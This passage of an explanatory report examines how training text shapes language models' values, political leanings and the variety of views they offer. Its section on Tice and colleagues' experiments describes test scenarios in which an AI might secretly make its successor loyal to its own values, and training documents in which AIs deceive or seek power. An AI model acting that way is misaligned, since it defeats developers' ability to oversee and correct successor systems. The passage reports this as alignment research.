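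This suggests that the two models' moral judgments differ in ways people notice. The date of the text may not be the reason, since the models also differ in size and post-training. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its training cutoff, and that talking to Talkie cannot establish what people in 1930 believed.

Scanned books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text, and parliamentary debates make up 0.4%. At best, its answers reflect the views in books that one university kept. Talkie's training text also includes newspapers, patents and court cases, so a difference between the two models' answers could come from what changed between 1913 and 1930 or from the different sources.

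Later text gets in as well. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie correctly identifies the American president of 1936. Post-training can also introduce later text, because the example answers usually come from modern people or models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if all but a short list of words, such as "the" and "this", came from a passage written before 1914. Modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples.

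Forecasters could learn more from models whose cutoffs are a year apart. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two such series, twelve TiMaGPT models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, trained on Wikipedia and news, and yearly ChronoGPT models from 1999 to 2024. Their developers wanted to test financial and other forecasts with models that had no text from after the forecast date, but the same models could answer questions about rent caps. To separate changed opinions from a changed mix of sources, someone would have to train each year's model twice, once on the text as it came and once with each type of source held at its first-year share. Any difference between the two models' answers, beyond the noise between training runs, would come from the changed mix.

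## Estimating how strongly training text moves a model

A forecaster who has predicted how the views in training text will change still needs to know how far a model's disposition moves in response, which is called the sensitivity. The best way to measure it is to train several models from scratch on text that differs in one respect, but this is expensive and few researchers have done it. Training a finished model on additional text is cheaper but resembles ordinary pretraining less closely. Comparing existing models with their training data provides even weaker evidence, because it can only show that the two agree.

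### Models trained from scratch

Tice and colleagues compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training text. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. By design, the training text differed between models only in what it contained about AI systems.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either build in the developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues call the second action misaligned, and a model's score is how often it chooses the misaligned action across the scenarios. They averaged scores over eight formats to reduce the effects of wording and option order.

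For 2,671 of the scenarios, the researchers had other models write documents about AIs in similar situations, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each scenario got about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaves well and about as many in which it misbehaves. The good-behaviour documents made up about 1% of one model's training text, and the misbehaviour documents made up about 1% of another's. The researchers used the other 1,503 scenarios, which had no matching documents, to test whether any effect spread.

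| Training text | Base model, matched scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training, matched scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Good-behaviour documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Misbehaviour documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good-behaviour documents in mid-training only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
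| Misbehaviour documents in mid-training only | 67% | 60% | 42% |

The last column gives results under a standing instruction that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

The good-behaviour documents cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, and by almost as much on the held-out scenarios. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. It could explain some of the 6-point rise from the misbehaviour documents, but could hardly explain the 36-point fall.

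The filtering result is the closest to a forecaster's problem because it shows what happens when text that people really published disappears. The team removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and replaced it with repeats of the rest. Misaligned choices fell by 14 points, to 31%. The filtered model may have known too little about AI to understand some scenarios, but confusion can't explain the fall, because random guessing would have produced misaligned choices 50% of the time. The filter caught general discussion of AI as well as text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

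### Why good examples had the larger effect

The misbehaviour documents raised the score by only 6 points, although it could have risen by 55. One plausible reason is that the web already contains many warnings and stories about AI turning on people, so more of them added little. Detailed accounts of an AI that is tempted to misbehave and declines are probably much rarer. Tice and colleagues note that their good-behaviour documents often describe the AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it, which gives the model an example of how to handle the choice. The filtered model was trained on almost no examples of AIs in such situations, good or bad, and did much worse than the model trained on good examples.

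The timing of the documents complicates this explanation. When Tice and colleagues added the misbehaviour documents only during mid-training, misaligned choices rose by 22 points on the matched scenarios and by 20 on the held-out ones. The model trained on them throughout became less misaligned early in mid-training, even though their proportion stayed the same. They have no clear explanation for this. The 6-point figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of negative text in general, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that hostile coverage of a subject has little influence.

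The added documents also matched the test very closely, which probably made the good examples more effective than ordinary text would have been. The team tried two other sets of documents during mid-training. One consisted of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. It had 881 million tokens, compared with roughly 500 million for the matched documents, but reduced misaligned choices far less. The other, a set of stories about a virtuous character, also did much worse than the matched documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that similarity to the test may be the main reason.

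The held-out scenarios cover the same kinds of risk as the matched ones, so they show only that the effect can spread within a subject. The models barely differed on a test of general personality traits such as extraversion. Changes in public writing are also seldom as focused as these documents. If novelists began to portray landlords more kindly, a model's answers about rent caps would probably move much less than the 36 points measured in this experiment.

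### How much survives post-training

All these models went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterwards, the model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34% of the time and the one with good-behaviour documents 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, so

**survival = 25 / 36 ≈ 0.7**

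The figure ranges from 0.61 to 0.81, depending on which of four standing instructions Tice and colleagues gave the model. They got the highest value by telling the model only that it is an AI assistant, which is also the closest match to how they tested the base models.

The effects of other changes to the text survived less well. Under the same instruction as in the table, survival was about 0.4 for both the filtering and the misbehaviour documents added in mid-training. It was negative for the misbehaviour documents added throughout, where a 6-point rise became a 13-point fall. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The good-behaviour documents also lowered the base model's scores for traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference.

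The 0.7 survival estimate may not transfer to other topics or to commercial models. The safety examples in this post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and barely covered the deception and power-seeking in the test. Post-training directly on those subjects would probably remove more of the pretraining effect. For rent caps, survival could be near 0.7 if post-training ignores housing policy, and much lower if it includes many even-handed answers on the subject. The experiment also left out the long reinforcement learning that large developers now use. However, Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining's influence grows with model size and the amount of data.

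They also ran the test on the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose post-training recipe they had followed closely. It was trained without their added documents and made misaligned choices 13% of the time, about 20 points lower than their ordinary-text model. Other differences in training therefore had nearly as large an effect as the good-behaviour documents, which produced a 25-point change.

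For a topic that post-training leaves alone, 0.7 is a reasonable starting value, with 0.4 as a cautious alternative.

### State media in Chinese training text

The best evidence about real political text comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its six studies, most of them about China, follow state-coordinated media (text that a government scripts or selects) from the web to chatbots' answers. The paper's collection has 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

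The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set built from Common Crawl. Of its 189 million documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared enough five-word sequences with the state-coordinated articles to suggest copying. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off for a match. One judged 86% of the pairs to be copies of each other or of a common source, and the other judged 95% to be.

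The share was much higher on political subjects. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, while documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were mostly full or partial copies elsewhere on the web, so a forecaster who counted only those sites would miss most of this text, and blocking or removing them would leave most of it in the training data.

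Commercial developers don't publish their training sets, so the second study looked for signs of the same text in their models. Waight and colleagues gave five models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether they could supply the other ten. The models nearly reproduced the ending for 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the text affected the models' opinions.

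### Adding text to a finished model

The third study tested for such an effect. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English. A separate model compared the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with answers from a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning.

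After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. All three kinds of text moved the answers in that direction, but scripted news moved them most. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy. Because the unscripted articles covered similar events, the extra effect of the scripted ones probably came from how they presented those events.

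The 80% measures how often one answer was more favourable than another, not how far opinion shifted. A small change that appears in nearly every answer would also produce a high figure. Two identical models would score 50%, so the measure can't be put directly into the forecasting formula. It also can't rise above 100%, so the next 57,600 articles could add little more than 20 points, however much they changed the answers.

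The experiment also exaggerates what 6,400 articles would do in ordinary pretraining. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese, so the new articles probably made up much of its Chinese text on politics. They came at the end of pretraining, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. To save compute, the team updated only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

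A smaller experiment comes closer to testing a change of source. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes. The models then debated simulated users with different political views, and receptiveness was measured by how often a model ended up adopting the user's position. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia version was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right.

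Both encyclopedias cover similar political subjects, so this result supports the idea that changing who writes about a subject can move a model. The Wikipedia articles may have had little effect because Qwen's pretraining text probably already included much of Wikipedia. The articles were again concentrated at the end of training, and a few thousand Grokipedia articles scattered through trillions of tokens would have a much smaller effect.

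In 2023, Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on partisan news and social media posts, and found that the models' political leanings shifted modestly. Both models are now mainly of historical interest, and neither had the post-training that shapes a modern assistant's answers.

### What audits of commercial models add

If state-coordinated text affects commercial models, the effect should be strongest in that text's language. In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers to hide the original language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With a model as judge, the figures for China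 were 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. These two studies show a real difference between the languages, but state media may not be the only cause, because people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English even without state instructions.

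The sixth study looked for the pattern in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more often models described its government more favourably in its own language than in English. Answers about the United States and China didn't follow this pattern, so a generally more positive tone in some languages doesn't explain it. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and a correlation can't separate the effects of state media from those of censorship on everyone else's writing. Separating the two matters less for forecasting, because both change who gets to write the public text.

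The team repeated several of the studies on newer models. *Cross-National Audit* covers models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and again finds more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Newer models still describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. So the link between language and answers has lasted through several rounds of new training data and post-training.

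Changes in method make it hard to tell whether the effect has grown. The new audit leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original kept them. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the comparison covers different questions for each model. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases. Only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, which could explain part of the rise.

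### Correlations between training text and answers

Ceron and colleagues compared open models with their training text on a wider range of political issues. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and used models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured the datasets' positions on eight policy issues and compared these positions with the open models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides.

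| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Model | Correlation of stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 1.77 | Olmo 3 base | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Mid-training | 1.66 | Olmo 3 base | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 2.27 | Falcon 2 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 2.55 | Pythia | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Fine-tuning | 6.28 | Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | 0.96 |
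| Olmo 3 preference pairs | Preference tuning | 4.46 | Olmo 3 after preference tuning | 0.93 |

The labelling missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be somewhat higher. Political documents of either kind made up about 5.4% of the pretraining sets and 2.5% of the post-training sets, but those in the post-training sets leaned much further left.

The correlations are high, but we can infer little about sensitivity from them. The correlation would be 1 whether a model's stance on every issue were exactly half as strong as its training text's or exactly twice as strong. Each correlation is also based on only eight issues, and most of the correlations come from versions of a single model, Olmo 3.

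The pretraining sets are also very similar. In each one, between 62% and 72% of the documents with a political lean are left-leaning. Pythia is the only model that leans slightly towards restrictive migration policy, even though all the datasets lean the same way on that issue. Its correlation isn't statistically significant, partly because it gave many invalid answers. Ceron and colleagues say their results don't show that changing the data would change the models.

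The study is still useful for choosing what to forecast. The models had their weakest stance on law and order, which was also the issue with the weakest stance in most of the datasets. A forecaster should expect a model's current answers to be less settled on issues where the training text is evenly divided.

### Share of the topic, not share of the web

A source can make up a tiny share of the whole training set and still supply much of the text on one subject. Suppose all the state-coordinated documents on a Chinese political topic favour the government, and half of the other documents do. If the state-coordinated documents make up 24% of the text on that topic, then 62% of all documents on it favour the government (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5). Removing the state-coordinated documents would lower that to 50%, a fall of 12 points. A forecaster who instead used their 1.64% share of the whole training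 set would predict a fall of only 0.8 points.

In pretraining, a model learns which words are likely to follow a given passage. For a passage about rent caps, the most useful guide is other text about rent caps. Millions of football reports do little to change how likely the model is to argue for or against a cap. The rent-cap forecaster should therefore ask what share of text on rents comes from local newspapers, even if they supply less than 1% of all text.

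The effects of training text often spread beyond its topic or language. In the experiment with Llama 2, training on simplified Chinese also shifted answers in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Waight and colleagues attribute this to shared written characters, which the model treats as the same tokens. In their audit of commercial models, answers in Chinese were often more favourable to Russia and North Korea as well. Text on rent caps could similarly affect answers on other housing policies, so a forecaster should test a few related topics.

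Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is uncommon in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. A housing ministry in a small country could meet all these conditions, while an American newspaper chain writing about rents in English competes with far more text from other sources.

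### Why no single sensitivity figure exists

A forecaster would like a rule such as "one more per cent of text moves a disposition by so many points". Tice and colleagues' models show how badly such a rule would work, even for one disposition in models of one size:

| Change to the training text | Share of all tokens | Change in misaligned choices (base model) | Points per 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
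| Removing AI discussion | 9% | −14 | 1.5 |
| Adding misbehaviour documents throughout | 1% | +6 | 6 |
| Adding good-behaviour documents throughout | 1% | −36 | 36 |
| Adding good-behaviour documents in mid-training only | 0.09% | −39 | about 430 |

The largest figure is nearly 300 times the smallest, partly because of how closely the text matched the test and partly because of when it appeared. Mid-training text had a much larger effect per token, even after post-training. The model that had good-behaviour documents throughout training made fewer misaligned choices after post-training (9% against 14%), but it had trained on about 11 times as many tokens of them. Pages that score well with a developer's quality classifier and are repeated in mid-training could therefore have more influence than their share of the crawl suggests. Local news could have less if it scores poorly.

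The effect also levels off as the documents' share of the topic grows. When the good-behaviour documents were added to ordinary web text, they made up about a tenth of what the filter would count as AI discussion, and the base model made misaligned choices 9% of the time. With filtered web text, they made up most of the AI discussion, and the base model made misaligned choices 4% of the time. A several-fold increase in their share reduced misaligned choices by only 5 percentage points. Another reading is that ordinary web text contains very little about AIs facing such choices, so the documents dominated that narrower subject in both models' training text. Either way, the first few documents on a little-discussed subject probably have more effect than the same number on a widely discussed one.

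Post-training has its own dose-response curve, which can be steeper. Liu and colleagues found that, on questions the training covered, models exaggerated the majority view in the data.

The forecasting formula expresses sensitivity in a different unit, the change in a model's score per unit of change in the text's score on the same topic. A value of 1 means that the model's answers shift as much as the balance of views in its training text. None of these experiments measures this for an ordinary policy question, so any range is a judgment. For a well-covered topic such as rent caps, 0.2 to 1 seems reasonable, though values could be higher on topics with little text.

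In the earlier rent-cap example, the text's score fell by 0.2. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and survival of 0.4, the released model's score would fall by 0.016, or 0.8 points in the percentage of supporting answers. With a sensitivity of 1 and survival of 0.7, it would fall by 0.14, or 7 points. Both shifts are below the default noise floor of 8 points.

A forecaster with some computing power can narrow the range by experiment. They could train several copies of an open base model on an extra billion tokens each, varying the balance of views on rent caps between copies, and then give every copy the same post-training. Repeating each run with the documents in a new random order would show how much of the difference between copies is due to chance. Text added late in training can have an unusually large effect, so the result is better treated as an upper estimate of the effect of similar text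 spread throughout pretraining.

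## Estimating what AI-written text does to variety

AI-written text can reduce the number of positions a model offers while leaving its average answer almost unchanged. Suppose 55% of passages on rents favour a cap, 42% oppose one, and 3% argue that the town should buy land and lease it to tenants' co-operatives. If the land-lease idea disappears and the other two keep their proportions, support for a cap rises by only 2 points, to 57%, which is well below the default noise floor of 8 points. But the next model may not mention land leasing to a tenant who asks for options.

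### How rare text drops out

Sampling alone can start model collapse. If one in 100 passages on rents proposes leasing land, a model that has learned the mix perfectly has a 1% chance of proposing it in each new passage. The chance that none of 100 new passages proposes it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on those passages would have no example of the idea, and neither would any model trained on the second one's output. A view that 55% of passages share is practically certain to appear in the sample, so repeated rounds of sampling and training remove rare content first.

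Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) and demonstrated it with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every 64-token block, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for up to nine generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34 on held-out text, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points.

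Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original text. Early collapse matters more for forecasting values, because a model can lose a minority view and still write fluently.

Some of the loss in their experiment came not from chance but from beam search, the method the models used to write text, which looks for highly probable continuations. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that such methods over-represent common text even if the model has learned its data perfectly. A larger sample reduces random loss but not this bias.

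### When human text stays in the mix

In Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment, each model's output replaced all earlier text. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training text with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories, then trained successors either on generated stories alone or on all the stories so far. Each generation got worse at predicting the original stories when the old text was replaced, but performance stayed as good or improved when the text accumulated. Larger sets of purely generated stories still led to a decline, so the benefit came from keeping the original text, not just from having more. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, accumulating data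 keeps the error below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they keep training on older crawls. But a model can permanently lose some variety even if its error stays below a fixed limit. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates images of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but later models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The model had largely avoided collapse by their definition, even though it had lost the kind of detail that corresponds to a minority view in text.

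A steady supply of new human text also helps preserve variety. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT model for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. With no real text, the variety of word sequences fell almost to zero. With 10% fresh real text in each round, variety held up and the model kept improving at predicting real articles.

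Their theorem sets an upper limit on the model's error. If each round adds the same amount of text and a fraction f of it is real, that limit after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^(−f), provided the model could learn at least that fast from real text alone. Halving the limit therefore takes 2^(1/f) times as many rounds, which is four times as many if half the new text is real and 1,024 times as many if only 10% is. The actual error may fall faster.

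Other work is less optimistic about small amounts of real text. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions are not enough to prevent collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. Researchers disagree partly because some count any lasting loss as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. The speed of collapse also matters. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues reduced the real share in stages from 100% to about a sixth, and could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages. For the next one or two model generations, a gradual loss of rare content is much more likely than a general breakdown.

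Training on new human text preserves only the views that text contains. Wang and colleagues prove that if the human text is consistently skewed, the models converge on the same skewed mix. If the co-operatives that favour land leasing all block crawlers, continuing to collect other people's writing won't bring their idea back.

### How much chance alone removes

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, provides a formula for random loss. In each round, a model fitted to the corpus writes M words, which replace a fraction a of it. The expected share of any minority form stays the same, because chance is as likely to favour it as to harm it on average. The share varies around that expectation as follows:

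**variance after one round = a² × share × (1 − share) / M**

For a view with a 1% share, full replacement (a = 1) and a million independent draws, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000,000. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points, so the view's share would typically end the round between 0.99% and 1.01%.

If the whole corpus kept being replaced without any new human text, the view would have a 99% probability of eventually disappearing by chance. But the average wait would be about 112,000 rounds, according to a standard result from population genetics, where the same mathematics describes rare genes, so a forecaster can ignore random loss on this scale.

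Web text contains far fewer independent draws than words. A 1,000-word article against rent caps usually opposes them throughout, so it counts as one draw on that question. A million words of such articles would provide only 1,000 draws. If a property firm generated all 1,000 articles from 20 prompts, and all articles from the same prompt took the same position, there would be only 20 draws.

| Independent draws | Standard deviation of a 1% view's share | Chance that the view is absent |
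|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 0.004% |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 37% |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 82% |

The first two rows are the better guide to the web as a whole, but the last two may be more accurate for a narrow local subject that only a few automated sites cover.

Riis also ran the process on books by Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 41% to 47% of the distinct words remained, but only about 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. When each round replaced a quarter of the text, more than 80% of the distinct words remained. Many words occur only once or twice in a book, so they are much more likely to be lost than a view with a 1% share would be. Still, the results suggest that an argument, which needs many words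 in the right order, can disappear before its vocabulary does.

Once Riis's model loses a word, it can never produce that word again. Large language models give some probability to almost any word, so a word that disappears from their output may still return.

### What publishing selects

Someone or something usually decides which drafts reach the public. Editors reject articles, search engines rank pages, and automated checks discard code that fails a test. Riis treats this selection as a separate force from chance. If text that expresses a view passes the filter at w times the rate of other text, then after one full replacement

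**new share = share × w / (share × w + 1 − share)**

With w = 0.5, a view with a 1% share falls to 0.5% after one round and 0.03% after five. The first drop is about 50 times the standard deviation due to chance in a million draws. Selection can also help a minority view. An editor who rejects articles that repeat familiar arguments might give land leasing a w of 2, which would nearly double its share.

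Riis proves that the long-run result depends on what publishers require. If they publish whatever matches the statistics of existing text, the corpus loses its long-range structure, until a short run of preceding words predicts the next word as well as a longer run does. If they require something that short-range imitation can't produce, such as a valid proof, some of that structure can last indefinitely. An argument about rents also has long-range structure if its conclusion relies on a premise several paragraphs earlier. The proofs concern simple word-sequence models, so they apply to modern models only by rough analogy.

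Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested filters on two models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the passages they kept. Rare forms disappeared first. The researchers also scored how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the best 70% of passages sustained the score, but keeping a random 70% did not.

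A larger model chose the best passages by checking whether they were consistent and whether a reader could recover and summarise their content. These checks don't measure whose opinion a passage expresses, so the filter could preserve clear writing while opinions became narrower. It could speed up the narrowing if one side's arguments score better. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a finding that selecting text with a reward model makes repeated training act like preference tuning.

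Published text also leaves out rejected alternatives. Riis notes that filtering text makes finished work easier to imitate but can remove the failed attempts that would show a learner how to search for an answer. A council's final report on rents may explain the cap it chose and omit the land-lease plan it discussed for months. *Technohybridism* (2026) emphasises that people make many of these choices about what to leave out even when a model writes the draft. The choices can narrow public language before anyone trains another model on it.

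### How alike current models are

If current models give similar answers, text from many of them adds fewer independent draws than there are models. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times per category. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Even when a model avoided the usual answer, it often gave the same alternative as other models. Among condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

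Word frequency in ordinary text does not explain this agreement. The most common answer made up 63% of answers on average, but would have made up 12% if models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency. In three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest shift towards the common answers. The models were also more uniform than people in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data. AI-written text may therefore be narrower than the text the models learned from, even before any random loss of variety.

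One-word answers are an extreme case, and the evidence from longer answers is harder to interpret. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" in which different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest contained many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier or a pickpocket.

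Schaeffer and colleagues also show that the similarity scores exaggerate agreement. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above the original study's threshold for close similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the agreement is real. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so pages that people generate with many different prompts should vary more than answers to a single question.

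Schaeffer and colleagues criticised the lack of a human comparison, which Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, have since provided for 23 open models in 13 languages. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers to the same prompt had these average similarities:

| Source of the two answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
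| Two different people | 0.657 |

Models' answers resembled one another more than people's answers did in every language except Basque. There were only about three human answers per prompt, but a gap this consistent is good evidence that switching models recovers some variety, though still leaves less than a group of people would provide.

The trend in how alike models' answers are is less clear than the current level. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist over successive releases, while Claude's newest generation moved the other way. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content and form. Repeated answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike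 on 14 of 21. The 18 models compared still tended to say similar things in different words, which does little to protect minority views.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity partly to overlapping web data and similar training methods. If so, more developers won't necessarily bring more viewpoints. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) trained GPT-2 models on the same amount of generated text from either one source model or several. Using several sources helped slightly when all the training text was generated, though the evidence was weak. The benefit disappeared when only half the text was generated.

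### Estimating the loss for one viewpoint

A forecaster can estimate selection directly by comparing human-written and AI-written pages from the same recent crawl. Suppose land leasing appears in 3% of the human pages about rents and 1% of the AI-written ones. If the older text that trained the models also had about 3%, AI-written text keeps a third of the view's share. Let h be the share in human text, r the fraction that AI-written text keeps, and a the AI-written share of each new round of text. If each round replaces the one before, then

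**next share = (1 − a) × h + a × r × current share**

The share stops falling at h × (1 − a) / (1 − a × r). With h = 3% and r = 1/3, it settles at 2.5% if AI writes 24% of the text, roughly the current share of pages with AI-written text. It settles at 1.8% if AI writes half, and at 0.4% if AI writes 90%. In the last case, the 10% of text that humans write keeps the idea from disappearing, but at only a seventh of its original share. If r were 1, the share would stay at 3% however much text AI wrote.

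The calculation assumes that r stays constant, but it may change. Detector errors would mix some AI-written pages into the human sample and hide part of the difference. Older crawls slow the decline, except on subjects too new to appear in them. If land-lease supporters stop publishing or block crawlers, h falls too, and the final share falls in proportion.

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) also uses a single generation to forecast losses in later ones. It calculates the probability that rare content disappears within a set number of generations when each model trains on fixed amounts of fresh real data and its predecessor's output. It cites earlier work in which feedback loops harmed minority groups' representation more than other groups'. The collapse experiments described here measured words, grammar, prediction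 and images, so applying their results to political viewpoints is an inference.

To detect such a loss, a forecaster should ask each model what the town could do about rents, classify the proposals by position, and record each position's share. These shares give the effective number of positions, a measure Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors. It is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each position's share, and it equals 3 when three positions are equally common. For shares of 55%, 42% and 3% it is 2.2, and it falls to 2.0 if the 3% position disappears. That drop looks minor, so the forecaster should also report the rare position's share. Confirming a fall from 3% to 1.8% at two standard errors would take about 1,300 independent answers from each model.

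## Checking whether traits grow when models learn from earlier models

Each generation of models might add a little to the lean it inherits from the last. Suppose half of the human-written passages on rents favour a cap, and a model trained on them favours a cap in 55% of what it writes. People publish that writing, a crawl collects it, and the next model learns from text slightly more favourable to caps. If that model adds another 5 points, the lean could grow with every release even though nobody has changed their mind. This process would move the average answer, whereas a loss of variety mostly affects rare positions.

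### A linear model of the loop

Let a be the AI-written fraction of the training text on a topic. Let b be the lean that models add, which is the support for a cap in a model's writing minus the support in the text it learned from. If each round of text replaces the one before, then

**next share = (1 − a) × human share + a × (current share + b)**

The loop settles when the next share equals the current one. At that point, the text exceeds the human share by

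**long-run excess = a × b / (1 − a)**

With b = 5 points, the long-run excess is 1.7 points if AI writes 25% of the text, 5 points at 50%, and 45 points at 90%. The last figure can't be taken literally, since it would push total support above 100% wherever more than 55% of human passages favour a cap. It would also take many rounds to reach, since the excess at 90% is 4.5 points after one round and 18 after five. At 25%, the first round produces 1.25 of the 1.7 points.

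The formula assumes that a model passes on the whole of any shift in its training text. The earlier estimates of sensitivity (0.2 to 1) and survival (0.4 to 0.7) suggest that it passes on only a fraction k, somewhere between 0.08 and 0.7. The long-run excess is then a × b / (1 − a × k), which is much smaller when AI writes most of the text:

| AI-written share | k = 1 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
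| 25% | 1.7 points | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
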